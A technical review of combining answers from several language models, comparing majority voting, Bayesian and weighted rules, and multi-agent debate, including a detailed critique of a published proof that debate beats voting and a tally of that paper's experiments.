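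The causes of shared errors are less clear than their size. All 15 models in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this tendency explained only 17% of the typical model's persistent error. Faulty answer keys explained little of the rest. Similar training text is an obvious possible cause, but neither this study nor the others above isolated its effect.

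### Predicting which models fail together

Since a developer's name is an unreliable guide to which models fail together, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared failures from the way models write. They collected about 190,000 responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to compare the responses with each other. Such programs shorten text by exploiting its patterns. If one response helps the program compress another, the two share patterns and the distance between them is small.

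Part of this distance reflects only which characters the responses use and how often. To remove that part, Tieman and Markou scrambled the order of the bytes in each response, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distances that the scrambled ones could not predict. They call this remainder "inferred generative-process diversity" and interpret it as a sign of how differently two models produce text.

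They then tested the same models on ten separate benchmarks, asking every question five times. For each pair of models, they calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer in cases where at least one was wrong. They estimated the chance rate from the other 36 models' mistakes on each question rather than from random choice, so a tempting wrong option did not by itself count as a link between two models.

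Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer failures. After controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation between difference in writing and shared failure was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly different from zero on only four. Shared failure above chance (maximum 1) was 0.167 for the group of pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the least similar group, so even those pairs failed together more than chance predicts.

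The relationship is weak, with a correlation of −0.216 that accounts for about 5% of the variation left after the controls. It also depends on the scrambling step. Without that step, greater distance went with slightly more shared failure. The study is observational and covers pairs of models, so it doesn't show that choosing distant models would make a vote more accurate.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 4,928 mixtures of their models, and none was significantly better than a team made up only of copies of the most accurate model. Among mixtures of five, a team's error depended almost entirely on how accurate its members were and hardly at all on how correlated their errors were. When they mixed five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than the average for the single-model teams, but no lower than that of the best model's team.

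## What can an exchange of answers do that a fixed rule cannot?

Majority voting combines answers without communication, but it counts them all equally, even when some agents relied on the same source or have a poor record. Better fixed rules exist, so a debate may beat a majority vote only because the vote was a poor rule, not because the agents learned from one another. A stricter test compares the debate with the best fixed rule applied to the same first answers.

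### How a Bayesian weighs dependent answers

Suppose five agents choose between two answers, A and B, which are equally likely to be correct beforehand. Each agent is right 70% of the time. Three of them rely on the same source and always agree, while the other two work independently. On one question, the three answer B and the two answer A.

A majority vote picks B. A Bayesian who knows about the common source counts the three as one piece of evidence. Each independent piece multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. There are two pieces for A and one for B, so

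odds of A = 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3

which is a probability of 70%. A Bayesian who wrongly treated all five answers as independent would get the reverse, 70% for B.

Over many questions, the vote always follows the three and is right 70% of the time. The Bayesian follows the majority of three independent sources, which is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. The two methods disagree only when both independent agents oppose the three. This happens on 21% of questions, and the Bayesian is right on 70% of these. This gain needs no communication between the agents. The Bayesian's accuracy is still below the 84% that five independent agents would reach, because reweighting the answers cannot add independent sources.

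Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this loss for sources that give numerical estimates. They showed that a group of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on the group's precision tend to be very low. The smaller number equals the effective number of voters if the sources are equally accurate, every pair has the same correlation, and the errors follow a bell curve.

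In the five-agent example, the average correlation between agents is 0.3, so the effective number of independent agents is 2.27, even though there are three independent sources. The number is below three because the formula weights all agents equally, which gives the common source three votes out of five. A Bayesian who gives each source one vote raises the effective number to three.

Reweighting can't help when agents are interchangeable, such as copies of one model, but a fixed rule can still use the size of the majority. In the test with trap questions, one question in five is a trap. Agents are right 20% of the time on traps and 90% of the time on ordinary questions. When eleven agents split 6–5 or 7–4, the question is probably a trap, because agents rarely divide so evenly on ordinary ones. The minority is therefore more likely to be right, and siding with it in those two cases raises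 accuracy from 80.2% to 81.5%.

With an unlimited number of agents, the leading answer would get 90% of the votes on every ordinary question and 80% on every trap. A rule that rejected any answer with exactly 80% support would never be wrong, whereas the majority vote would be right on 80% of questions. But the rule requires knowing exactly what share of agents the traps mislead. If the traps also drew 90% of the agents to the wrong answer, the votes would look the same on both kinds of question, and no rule based only on the votes could beat the majority.

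### Surprisingly popular answers

One way around this problem is to ask each voter both to answer the question and to predict how others will answer it. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) did this in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. Their rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it is a large, historic city. The minority who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 60% of people say yes, and that 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital. People who know both figures but not whether Philadelphia is the capital will predict a share between them. The actual share, 60%, is lower than the average prediction, so "no" is surprisingly popular.

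Asking people how confident they are would not be enough. Prelec and colleagues prove this with a pair of imaginary crowds of ideal Bayesians, one for Philadelphia and one for the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
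| Average prediction of the yes share | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are the same for both questions, so any rule that uses only these must give the same answer to both and get one wrong. The predictions differ, so they can be used to distinguish the two questions.

The proof that the surprisingly popular answer is always the best one relies on strong assumptions. It requires an infinitely large crowd whose members share the same prior and know how the votes would fall if each possible answer were correct. It also requires their private evidence to be independent given the correct answer.

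Real crowds don't meet these conditions, but the rule still helped. Across 490 questions, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general-knowledge questions, where most people predicted a nearly even split, so their predictions provided little useful information.

Prelec and colleagues showed the shared-source problem in a human crowd by asking art professionals to guess the prices of artworks. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. Each professional had sensibly allowed for the rarity of expensive works, and the vote counted that same information once for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule removed the bias by requiring only about 25% of the votes for a verdict of "expensive".

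### Weighting rules for language models

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, developed two fixed rules for panels of language models. The first, Optimal Weight, uses each model's accuracy. If a question has K options and a model is right with probability x, its vote gets the weight

w = ln[(K − 1)x / (1 − x)]

For K = 2, this is the logarithm of the odds that the model is right, so adding weights is the same as multiplying odds by Bayes' rule. Four models with accuracies of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% get weights of 2.20, 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41, so the best model is outvoted only when all three others disagree with it. In a simulation with these four models, the majority vote was right 85.1% of the time, the best model alone 90.3%, and Optimal Weight 91.4%.

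The simulation also shows that giving models equal votes can make the group less accurate than its strongest member. Mehrabi, Haeri Boroujeni and Razi (2026), in *From Talking Words to Sharing Thoughts*, calculated when this happens with three models. If the models err independently and one is right 90% of the time, the majority vote is less accurate than that model alone whenever the other two share an accuracy below 75%.

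Ai and colleagues prove that Optimal Weight is the best possible rule if the models' answers are independent given the correct answer. It follows that a majority vote is best when all the agents are equally accurate, as copies of one model are. The eleven agents above could do better by sometimes siding with the minority because their case doesn't meet the proof's assumptions. The proof also covers questions of varying difficulty, but it assumes that even on the hardest question each agent is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one, which excludes trap questions.

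Measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers, but the second rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity, needs only the agents' answers to many questions. It uses them to calculate how often each pair of agents agrees. Ordinary surprising popularity can use the same agreement rates in place of people's predictions. For each answer, it takes the number of votes received and subtracts the number predicted from the other agents' answers. The inverse rule instead subtracts the number that would be predicted if those agents had answered differently.

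In Ai and colleagues' model, the correct answer's average lead is largest under the inverse rule, smaller under a majority vote, and smallest under ordinary surprising popularity. A larger average lead does not always mean more correct decisions, but in the simulation above the rules ranked in the same order by accuracy. The inverse rule was right 90.5% of the time, and ordinary surprising popularity 79.9%.

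The gains on real questions were smaller. A majority vote of four models, including GPT-4o, scored 89.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The inverse rule scored 90.0%, and Optimal Weight with estimated accuracies scored 90.4%, but the best of the four models alone scored 91.0%. On two other datasets, Optimal Weight beat the best model by about half a point.

These results depend on treating frequent agreement as a sign of accuracy. That is reasonable when mistakes are independent, since two accurate models will often agree. It fails in the five-agent example, where three agents agree because they share a source. Suppose again that these three say B and the other two say A. The agreement rates predict 3.21 votes for B, but B gets only 3, so ordinary surprising popularity picks A. Over many questions, this rule makes the same choices as the Bayesian and is right 78.4%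 of the time. The inverse rule subtracts only 1.79 votes from B, which increases B's lead. It always follows the three agents, as the majority vote does, so both are right 70% of the time.

We can't tell from agreement rates alone which interpretation is correct, because the same pattern of answers would appear if the three agents were always right and the other two made correlated mistakes. To decide between the interpretations, we need some questions with known answers or information about how the agents reached their answers.

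A 2026 method by Mehrabi and colleagues uses each model's record on questions with known answers, broken down by subject. It repeatedly adjusts the probabilities that the models assign to each option, using an algorithm borrowed from error correction in radio signals, and the models produce no further text. With small models of seven or eight billion parameters, it scored 79.8% on MMLU, compared with 73.5% for a majority vote, 72.5% for debate and 77.6% for the best single model. A fixed calculation therefore did better than both voting and debate, although it used a record of past accuracy that neither of them did.

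In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) use the text of the agents' reasoning to reassign voting weight. They sampled one small model 128 times per question and divided the samples into 16 groups. A group whose samples disagree passes most of its weight to groups with similar reasoning. In one case, ten groups chose a wrong answer for unrelated reasons, while six chose the right answer for nearly the same reason. The method overturned the 10–6 majority.

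On MMLU-Pro, the delegation method scored 42.2% and the majority vote 40.7%. The majority vote may have scored lower partly because it used 16 group answers instead of all 128 samples and counted ties as wrong. The delegation method fails when the model is more consistent on a wrong answer than on the right one, which is likely when the samples share a misconception.

### The limit on exchanging bare answers

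If agents debate by sharing only their answers, and their final answers depend only on those first answers and perhaps chance, the debate cannot be more accurate than the best fixed rule.

To see why, write a for the complete list of first answers, such as "B, B, B, A, A". For each list, one answer is most likely to be correct, and the best fixed rule picks it. Its accuracy is

best accuracy = sum over all lists a of P(a) × (highest probability of any answer given a)

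The agents have only the list to work from, so they can't distinguish between questions that produce the same list. On those questions, their final answer can't be correct more often than the most likely answer. In the five-agent example, the limit is 78.4%, however many rounds the agents talk. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, the principle in information theory that processing a message can't add information about its subject.

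The limit applies to the best fixed rule, which is often not the majority vote. If the three agents who share a source know this, they can recognise that their single source is outnumbered and switch to A. The debate would then beat the majority vote, but it would add no information that a Bayesian with the same knowledge lacked. It could still be useful, because the person who counts the votes may not know about the shared source.

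An exchange can also destroy information. If five independent agents are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. If they all adopt the answer of the most persuasive agent, and persuasiveness has nothing to do with accuracy, the final vote is right only 70% of the time. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* reports that some researchers have found human crowds less accurate after their members communicate, presumably because their errors become correlated. A vote on the final answers ignores the initial ones, which may have contained more information.

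Agents can exceed the limit if their later answers draw on information that their first answers left out, such as the strength of their evidence. *The Coin Guessing Game*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes two players who receive hints of different quality about a coin and may tell each other only their best guess, heads or tails. They guess again each round and can still resolve their disagreement.

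For example, suppose each hint is equally likely to be strong, and right 80% of the time, or weak, and right 60% of the time. Each player knows only the strength of their own hint. One has a strong hint of heads and the other a weak hint of tails, so a vote on their first guesses is a tie. The player with the weak hint doesn't know how strong the other's hint is, but reasons that a guess based on it is right 70% of the time, and switches to heads. The player with the strong hint stays. They now agree on heads, which is right with probability 73%. Their decisions to switch or stay reveal how strong their hints are, which their first guesses did not.

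Agents can also tell one another how they reached their answers. Suppose a Bayesian thinks it equally likely that the three agents who say B share a source and that all five agents worked independently. It then gives A a probability of 63%. If the three show that they worked separately, B becomes the better answer, at 70%. Over many questions, though, knowing whether the three share a source would raise the Bayesian's accuracy only from 80.2% to 81.0%. With language models, the written reasoning may provide this information, for example by showing that three agents all misread the question in the same way.

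### When stating a belief is not enough

Two agents each look at a different fair coin and must say whether the coins match. Each gives a match a probability of 50% before looking and still does afterwards, because the other coin is equally likely to be heads or tails. If the agents tell each other only their probabilities, both hear the "50%" they expected and learn nothing. They agree, but can only guess. If they instead tell each other what they saw, both know the answer.

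Economists have studied this difference between exchanging beliefs and exchanging evidence since the 1970s. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people start with the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have quite different information. Common knowledge means that both know the probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

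The proof starts from the smallest event that is common knowledge between the two people. The first person's information divides this event into separate cases. The first person's probability must be q₁ in every case, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge, so the average over the cases is q₁. By the same argument, the second person's average is q₂. Both are averages over the same event under the same prior, so q₁ = q₂.

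Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In one of Aumann's examples, recast as a card game, someone draws one of four cards numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Ben each give the probability that it is either the 1 or the 4. Ann learns only whether the card is one of 1 and 2 or one of 3 and 4. Ben learns only whether it is the 4. Suppose it is the 1. Ann says 1/2, as she would for any card, and Ben, who knows only that it isn't the 4, says 1/3.

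They reach agreement if they keep talking. Ann can infer from Ben's "1/3" that the card is not the 4, but she already knew that, so she repeats "1/2". If the card had been the 3, she would now have said 0. Ben can therefore infer from her unchanged answer that the card is the 1 or the 2, and he moves to 1/2 as well. They would have reached the same answer by pooling their information.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that this process always ends in agreement if the two people have a common prior and can distinguish only finitely many possibilities. Agreement can take any number of rounds, and both people may repeat the same conflicting probabilities until the last round. The agreed probability may differ from the one they would reach by pooling their information, as in the coin example.

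They also proved that almost any small change to the probabilities removes such failures. Suppose each coin lands heads 51% of the time. An agent who sees heads now assigns a 51% probability to a match, and one who sees tails assigns 49%. Each agent's stated probability reveals how their coin landed, so exchanging beliefs conveys the same information as exchanging observations.

The biased coins also show how different the best fixed rule can be from a majority vote. If both coins are tails, both agents answer "no match" and are wrong. A rule that says "match" when the agents agree and "no match" when they differ is always right. But anyone applying this rule must know why each agent gave its answer, and the rule would be useless if an agent rounded 51% and 49% to "about half".

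A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* argues that people usually do better to share their observations and analysis than just their probabilities. An ideal Bayesian who hears "70%" can work out what the speaker must have seen, but a person often can't. In the review's example, two people have each seen a coin land heads, but don't know whether they saw the same flip. The coin is biased either 90% toward heads or 90% toward tails, so each is 90% sure that the bias is toward heads. Telling each other this brings both to 94%. If they also say which flip they saw, the probability becomes 90% if it was the same flip and about 99% if they saw different ones.

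A stated probability also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start out thinking every bias of a coin is equally likely. Someone who has seen one toss land heads gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and so does someone who has seen three heads and one tail. A listener who hears only "2/3" can't tell these cases apart, and so doesn't know how far to revise their own estimate.

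These theorems describe ideal reasoners, and it is hard to tell from a conversation whether the speakers reason that way. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that almost any finite exchange of probabilities could come from two ideal Bayesians. The only requirement is that once one of them is certain, the other immediately agrees. For example, two people could state 1/4 twice each and then both jump to 3/4. A debate transcript in which agents suddenly change their minds, or never do, is therefore weak evidence about whether they update by Bayes' rule. To test this properly, an experimenter must control what each agent knows.

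The theorems also concern agreement, not truth. If the common prior contains a false belief, two perfect reasoners can agree on a wrong answer.

### What copies of one model can exchange

Copies of one model that receive the same question don't have private evidence the way the two coin-watchers do. Their responses differ only because of random choices made during sampling, and those choices contain no information about the world. A copy with unlimited time to think would learn nothing from another copy, because it could work out for itself everything the other might write.

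Real models do a limited amount of reasoning per sample, so one sample may contain a useful step that another lacks. In the concert question, an agent that got 38.4 may read a response that gives 40. It can then test both numbers by adding 20%, and only 40 passes. The agent has learned no new fact about the concert, but it has done a calculation it didn't do the first time. The limit on exchanging bare answers doesn't apply here, because the final answer depends on the question as well as on the first answers.

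Exchanging answers helps most when an answer is easier to check than to find, and much less with questions of fact. If training left a model with the belief that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, its copies can produce many arguments for that belief but can't look up the answer. If one copy mentions Harrisburg, that might remind the others of something they also learned. If none does, the exchange gives them no new evidence.

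Agents can also check answers afresh without debate. An agent can reread the question and test its own answer without seeing a peer's response, or a separate model can read all the first responses and choose among them. A peer's response adds something beyond solitary checking if it contains a candidate answer or an argument that the agent would probably not have produced alone. To measure that contribution, an experiment has to compare agents that debate with agents that revise alone for the same number of rounds.

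Experimenters can also give agents private evidence by letting each one read different documents or use different tools. Models with different training may already have some, since one may have learned a fact that another did not. In Tumer and Ghosh's sonar experiment, averaging the networks' outputs was enough to benefit from their different measurements. Averaging would not help the two agents with fair coins, because each outputs 50% whatever it sees, so they have to tell each other how their coins landed.

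## How does the argument that debate beats voting run, and does its proof hold?

Hu and colleagues published their proof in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. They argue that an agent who reads a good response becomes more likely to answer correctly, so one good response can spread through the group. The published proof doesn't establish that debate beats majority voting, although a weaker form of the argument holds.

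### Readings of a question

Hu and colleagues use the usual debate protocol, except that a debate ends early if all the agents agree. Their model explains the agents' responses by a latent concept, written θ. One concept, θ*, is the true one. In the concert question, θ* could be the reading that takes 20% of the true audience, and its rival the reading that takes 20% of the reported one. An agent is unsure which concept applies and divides its belief among them. The probability that it gives a certain response is then an average over the concepts:

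P(response) = sum over θ of P(response given θ) × P(θ given the question and the peers' responses)

Estornell and Liu had already used latent concepts to model debate. In Hu and colleagues' example, the question is who won the 2021 Formula 1 championship, and the latent concept includes the fact that Max Verstappen won. A concept can therefore contain the answer as well as a way of reading the question.

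### How an agent updates

After each round, an agent revises its belief in each concept by Bayes' rule. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the agent rescales the results so that its beliefs add up to one:

belief in θ ∝ P(θ) × P(question given θ) × P(response 1 given θ) × … × P(response n given θ)

The first factor is the agent's prior, the second is the fit between the question and the concept, and the rest are the likelihoods of all the responses in the previous round.

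Suppose five agents work on the concert question and consider only the two readings above. They have no prior preference, but the wording favours the right reading by 2 to 1, so each gives it a probability of 67%. An agent with the right reading answers 40 three times in four and 38.4 otherwise. The wrong reading reverses these proportions. Each answer of 40 therefore multiplies the odds of the right reading by 3, and each answer of 38.4 divides them by 3.

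If three agents answer 40 and two answer 38.4, the odds become 2 × 27/9 = 6, or a probability of 86%. An agent's chance of answering 40 rises from 58% before the exchange to 68% after it. Hu and colleagues argue that repeating this step corrects mistakes, including those from biased training data.

### The assumptions and the two theorems

The argument needs six assumptions:

- Once the concept is fixed, an agent's response depends on nothing else in the question or the debate, apart from the agent's own parameters.
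- An agent is more likely to be right under the true concept than under any other.
- Every agent finds the question more probable under the true concept than under any other.
- No agent rules out any concept in advance.
- The agents' responses are independent of one another once the concept is fixed.
- At least one first response is more probable under the true concept than under any other.

Hu and colleagues call a response of the last kind strongly consistent with the true concept. In the concert example, any response of 40 qualifies.

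Their first theorem compares two sets of responses, one with at least one strongly consistent response and one with none. It states that agents who read the first set are, on average, more likely to be right in the next round. The second theorem states that the outcome of the debate is more likely to be right than the majority vote on the first answers. Its proof has three steps:

1. The accuracy of the first vote is at most the agents' average accuracy in round 0, plus a minor term.
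2. Because round 0 contains a good response, the agents' average accuracy rises in every round.
3. The accuracy of the final vote is at least the agents' average accuracy in the last round, minus another minor term.

If both minor terms are negligible, Hu and colleagues conclude, the debate beats the vote.

No one appears to have published a correction or critique of this proof. Hu and colleagues posted the paper in October 2025, and its public record showed no revisions as of February 2026. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, restate both theorems without disputing them, but add unspecified "mild regularity conditions" to the second. They also limit the theorems to what they call a corrective regime, and use them to design a system in which a lead agent consults its peers only when it is unsure. Their own theorem assumes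 that reading a good response raises the lead agent's accuracy by at least a fixed amount, which is close to what Hu and colleagues set out to prove.

The objections below are therefore original analysis. They come from checking the proof's steps, and the numerical examples are constructed for that purpose.

### Bad responses can outweigh a good one

Suppose only one of the five agents answers 40 and the other four answer 38.4. The odds of the right reading become 2 × 3/81, or about 0.07, so belief in it falls from 67% to 7%. An agent's chance of answering 40 in the next round falls from 58% to 28%. Reading the five responses makes the agents less accurate, even though one of the responses is good.

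This example also contradicts the first theorem as stated. If all five responses had instead said only that the question could be read either way, none would favour the true concept, so the theorem would rank this set below the one with a single 40. But these responses would leave the agents' belief at 67%, and the agents would do much better after reading them than after reading the other set.

The mistake is in a comparison halfway through the proof. Hu and colleagues correctly show that a set of responses containing a good one supports the true concept more than the same set without that response. They then conclude that it supports the true concept more than any other set that lacks a good response. This doesn't follow, because the two sets may also differ in their other responses.

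Step 2 of the second proof has a further gap, because the first theorem compares agents who have read a good response with agents who haven't, whereas step 2 compares agents with themselves one round earlier. Step 2 also needs a good response in every round, but the assumptions guarantee one only at the start. In the example above, each of the five agents has a 28% chance of answering 40 in the next round, so there is a 19% chance that none does.

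With three or more concepts, even a good response that nothing contradicts can lower an agent's accuracy. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time under the true concept, 80% under a second and 10% under a third, and its beliefs in them are 30%, 60% and 10%. Its overall accuracy is 76%. It then reads a response that has probability 0.5 under the true concept, 0.1 under the second and 0.45 under the third. Its belief in the true concept nearly doubles, to 59%, but its accuracy falls to 74% because its belief in the third concept also rises, while its belief in the much more accurate second concept falls. Hu and colleagues' lemma that accuracy rises with belief in the true concept can be relied on only when there are two concepts.

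### Can the theorem hold on average?

A defender of the theorem could reply that misleading sets of responses are rarer than helpful ones, so debate might still help on average. In the concert example, if the five first answers are independent, one round of debate raises an agent's average accuracy from 58.3% to 60.2% and the majority's accuracy from 65.3% to 66.7%.

But other numbers that meet the same assumptions give the opposite result. Suppose five judges must choose the better of two answers, and there are two standards they might apply. Under the right standard, a judge chooses correctly 95% of the time, and under the wrong one 40% of the time. After reading the question, each judge gives the right standard a probability of 60%. Each is then right 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 73% of the time, and a majority of five is right 87.4% of the time. Then the judges read one another's verdicts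 and update by the formula:

| Correct first verdicts | How often this happens | Belief in the right standard afterwards | Chance that the next vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.7% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 38.3% | 80% | 96.8% |
| 3 | 28.4% | 12% | 43.9% |
| 2 or fewer | 12.6% | under 1% | 32.1% |

Overall, the vote after the debate is right 74.3% of the time, 13 points lower than the vote before it. The average judge's accuracy also falls, from 73% to 70%. At least one judge's initial verdict is correct in 99.9% of cases, so a lack of correct initial verdicts can't explain the loss.

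Most of the damage comes from debates that begin with a correct majority of three to two. A judge with the right standard rarely errs, so a wrong verdict is 12 times as probable under the wrong standard as under the right one. A correct verdict is only 2.4 times as probable under the right standard as under the wrong one. Two wrong verdicts therefore outweigh three correct ones, and the judges lose confidence in the right standard.

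An ideal reasoner would not update this way. The formula treats each verdict as if the task's true standard had produced it, but each judge chose a standard for itself after reading the same question. Copies of one model make that choice at random, so their choices are not evidence of which standard is right. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves more generally that messages cannot add information about the answer when agents all have the same evidence. Any gain from the extra thinking in a debate is not part of the Bayesian argument.

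One could instead take the assumptions to mean that the true concept produces the first verdicts. The judges would then start out 95% accurate. Even a judge certain of the true concept is right only 95% of the time, so debate could not improve on the first vote, and the second theorem would still be false.

### The first vote is better than its average member

Step 1 of the proof treats the difference between the vote's accuracy and the agents' average accuracy as minor, but this difference is the whole benefit of voting. If independent agents are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote of seven is right 71% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 98% of the time. The difference is therefore at least 11 points for seven agents and 38 points for 101. It grows with group size in this case, although Hu and colleagues write that it becomes negligible in large groups.

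The proof would have a gap even if the two terms were small. Its three steps show only that the debate's accuracy exceeds the vote's accuracy minus the sum of these terms. Proving that debate beats voting would require showing that average accuracy rises by more than that sum, but step 2 gives no minimum for the rise.

The bound in step 1 does hold without an extra term on trap questions, where the majority vote is less accurate than the individual agents. But a good response is most likely to be outnumbered on these questions, so step 2 is least reliable there.

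The benefit of voting also tends to disappear during a debate. If all the agents end up agreeing, their final vote is no more accurate than any one of them. If seven agents start at 60% accuracy each and their first vote is 71% accurate, such a debate must raise each agent above 71% to beat that vote. Raising each agent to 68% would be a success by the standard of step 2, but the group would have done better to vote at the start.

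Near-complete agreement is common after debate. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a panel of judges was unanimous on 39.5% of cases before debate and 95.2% after one round. Batra and colleagues calculated that, after twelve rounds, the effective number of voters among three agents was between 1.02 and 1.07 when they debated, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they revised their answers alone. The final vote in those debates was barely more accurate than a single agent.

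Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives a stricter requirement by comparing a debate with a vote that costs the same number of tokens, the units in which models read and write text. The derivation uses the bell-curve approximation to a vote and measures an agent's margin over a coin toss by

z(p) = (p − ½) / √(p(1 − p))

where p is the agent's accuracy. For K agents, the debate wins only if

z(accuracy after debate) > z(accuracy before) × √(c × [1 + (K − 1)ρ])

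Here ρ is the correlation between the final answers, and c is the number of independent answers per agent that could have been generated with the debate's tokens. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, five agents debated for three rounds and used as many tokens as about 22 separate answers, so c was about 4.5. If such agents began at 60% accuracy and ended in complete agreement, they would need to reach roughly 85% to beat a vote among the separate answers that the same number of tokens could produce. Hu and colleagues' theorem compares debate with a vote on the debaters' own first answers, which is easier to beat.

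### Questions that mislead every agent

Hu and colleagues want debate to correct the correlated errors that a vote leaves in place, but one of their assumptions excludes much of the problem. They assume that every agent finds the question more probable under the true concept than under any rival, so the question is always evidence for the right reading. The wording of a trap question leads agents to a wrong reading, as when they take 20% off 48 because 48 is the only number given.

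The assumption still permits a misconception in an agent's prior, since the model requires only that no prior is zero. Suppose training has left every agent with prior odds of 10 to 1 against the right reading. If the question's wording favours that reading by 2 to 1, the odds are still 5 to 1 against it, and most first responses will be wrong. Each agent then treats those responses as further evidence for the misconception. Estornell and Liu analysed shared misconceptions in a closely related model and reached a much less hopeful result.

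The Formula 1 example shows another difficulty. If the concept includes the fact that Verstappen won, an agent who believes that Lewis Hamilton won has a different concept. Responses are then more plausibly independent given the concept, because it covers nearly everything the agents might have in common. But the assumption requires the question's wording to favour the true concept, and "Who won the championship?" is equally probable whoever won.

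The theorem also assumes a good first response, which excludes more of the hard cases. If five agents each have a 20% chance of being right on a trap question, the chance that none is right is 33%, and the theorem doesn't apply. The chance that exactly one is right is 41%, and that agent faces four wrong responses. The paper acknowledges in its limitations appendix that real tasks may lack a clear true concept and that agents' responses may not be independent.

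### Responses based on the same messages

The update formula also assumes that the responses are independent given the concept. Hu and colleagues concede that this assumption fails when agents copy one another or share strong biases, but they still consider it reasonable because the agents write their responses in parallel.

Writing in parallel stops agents from copying each other within a round, but in every round after round 0, they have all read the same earlier messages. Hu and colleagues' prompt gives each agent the other judges' verdicts and reasoning and tells it to consider them while making its own assessment. If a persuasive mistake in round 0 changes several agents' minds, their round 1 responses all repeat that mistake. An agent that treats those responses as separate pieces of evidence counts the same mistake several times.

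In the concert example with one good response, the first exchange lowered belief in the right reading to 7%. Suppose all five agents then answer 38.4. The formula starts from the original odds of 2 to 1 and divides them by 3 five times, which lowers that belief to below 1%. No agent found a new argument or checked a calculation between the two rounds, so the agents have become more certain only because they heard their own conclusion repeated.

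*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much such repetition should count. In its set-up, a source issues three reports about a yes-or-no fact, each right 65% of the time. If the reports agree and their errors are independent, they count as three reports and multiply the odds by about 6.4. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they count as only 1.7 independent reports and multiply the odds by about 2.9. If they are copies, they count as one report and multiply the odds by about 1.9.

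Telling an agent to count each source only once doesn't reliably solve the problem. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction almost perfectly, and their estimates moved further from the correct probability. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent, but it did better when they were copies. To weigh the messages in a debate properly, an agent would have to know how much each one depends on the others, and Hu and colleagues' formula has no term for that dependence.

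### What survives of the argument

The first proof does support a narrower claim. If the other responses stay the same, adding a response that favours the true concept raises an agent's belief in that concept. With only two concepts, it also raises the agent's accuracy.

The whole set of responses raises belief in the right reading only if the product of their likelihood ratios favours it. Four responses that each favour the wrong reading by 3 to 1 together favour it by 81 to 1, so a single good response must favour the right reading by more than 81 to 1 to outweigh them. This is possible if the response includes a check that the others can repeat. Suppose the agent who answers 40 also adds 20% and gets back to 48, and that this response is 100 times as probable under the right reading as under the wrong one. The odds become 2 × 100/81, or about 2.5, and belief in the right reading rises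 from 67% to 71%. Debate could then overturn a four-to-one majority that a vote would have followed.

For debate to beat the vote over many questions, such rescues must outnumber the cases in which agents abandon a correct majority. The assumptions don't ensure this, because they require a good response to favour the truth, but not more strongly than bad responses favour an error. Choi and colleagues' Bayesian model gives the truth no such advantage, and the average change in belief in that model is zero. Yoa and colleagues regard the two theories as compatible because each describes a different situation. That seems right about the mechanisms, but it doesn't show how often real debates resemble either situation.

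### Hu and colleagues' experiments

The paper tests debate in groups of seven agents, all copies of one model, for at most ten rounds. The six datasets cover judging which of two responses is better, truthfulness, the plausibility of statements about sports, and judging answers about images. The paper tests four models on each of the four text datasets and three on each of the two image datasets, for a total of 22 comparisons. It labels majority voting "SoM", after Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*.

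By a count of the published results, debate beats the vote in 15 comparisons, ties in one and loses in six:

| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Average difference from the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | +2.1 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5 | 1 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2 | 0 | 4 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1.5 |

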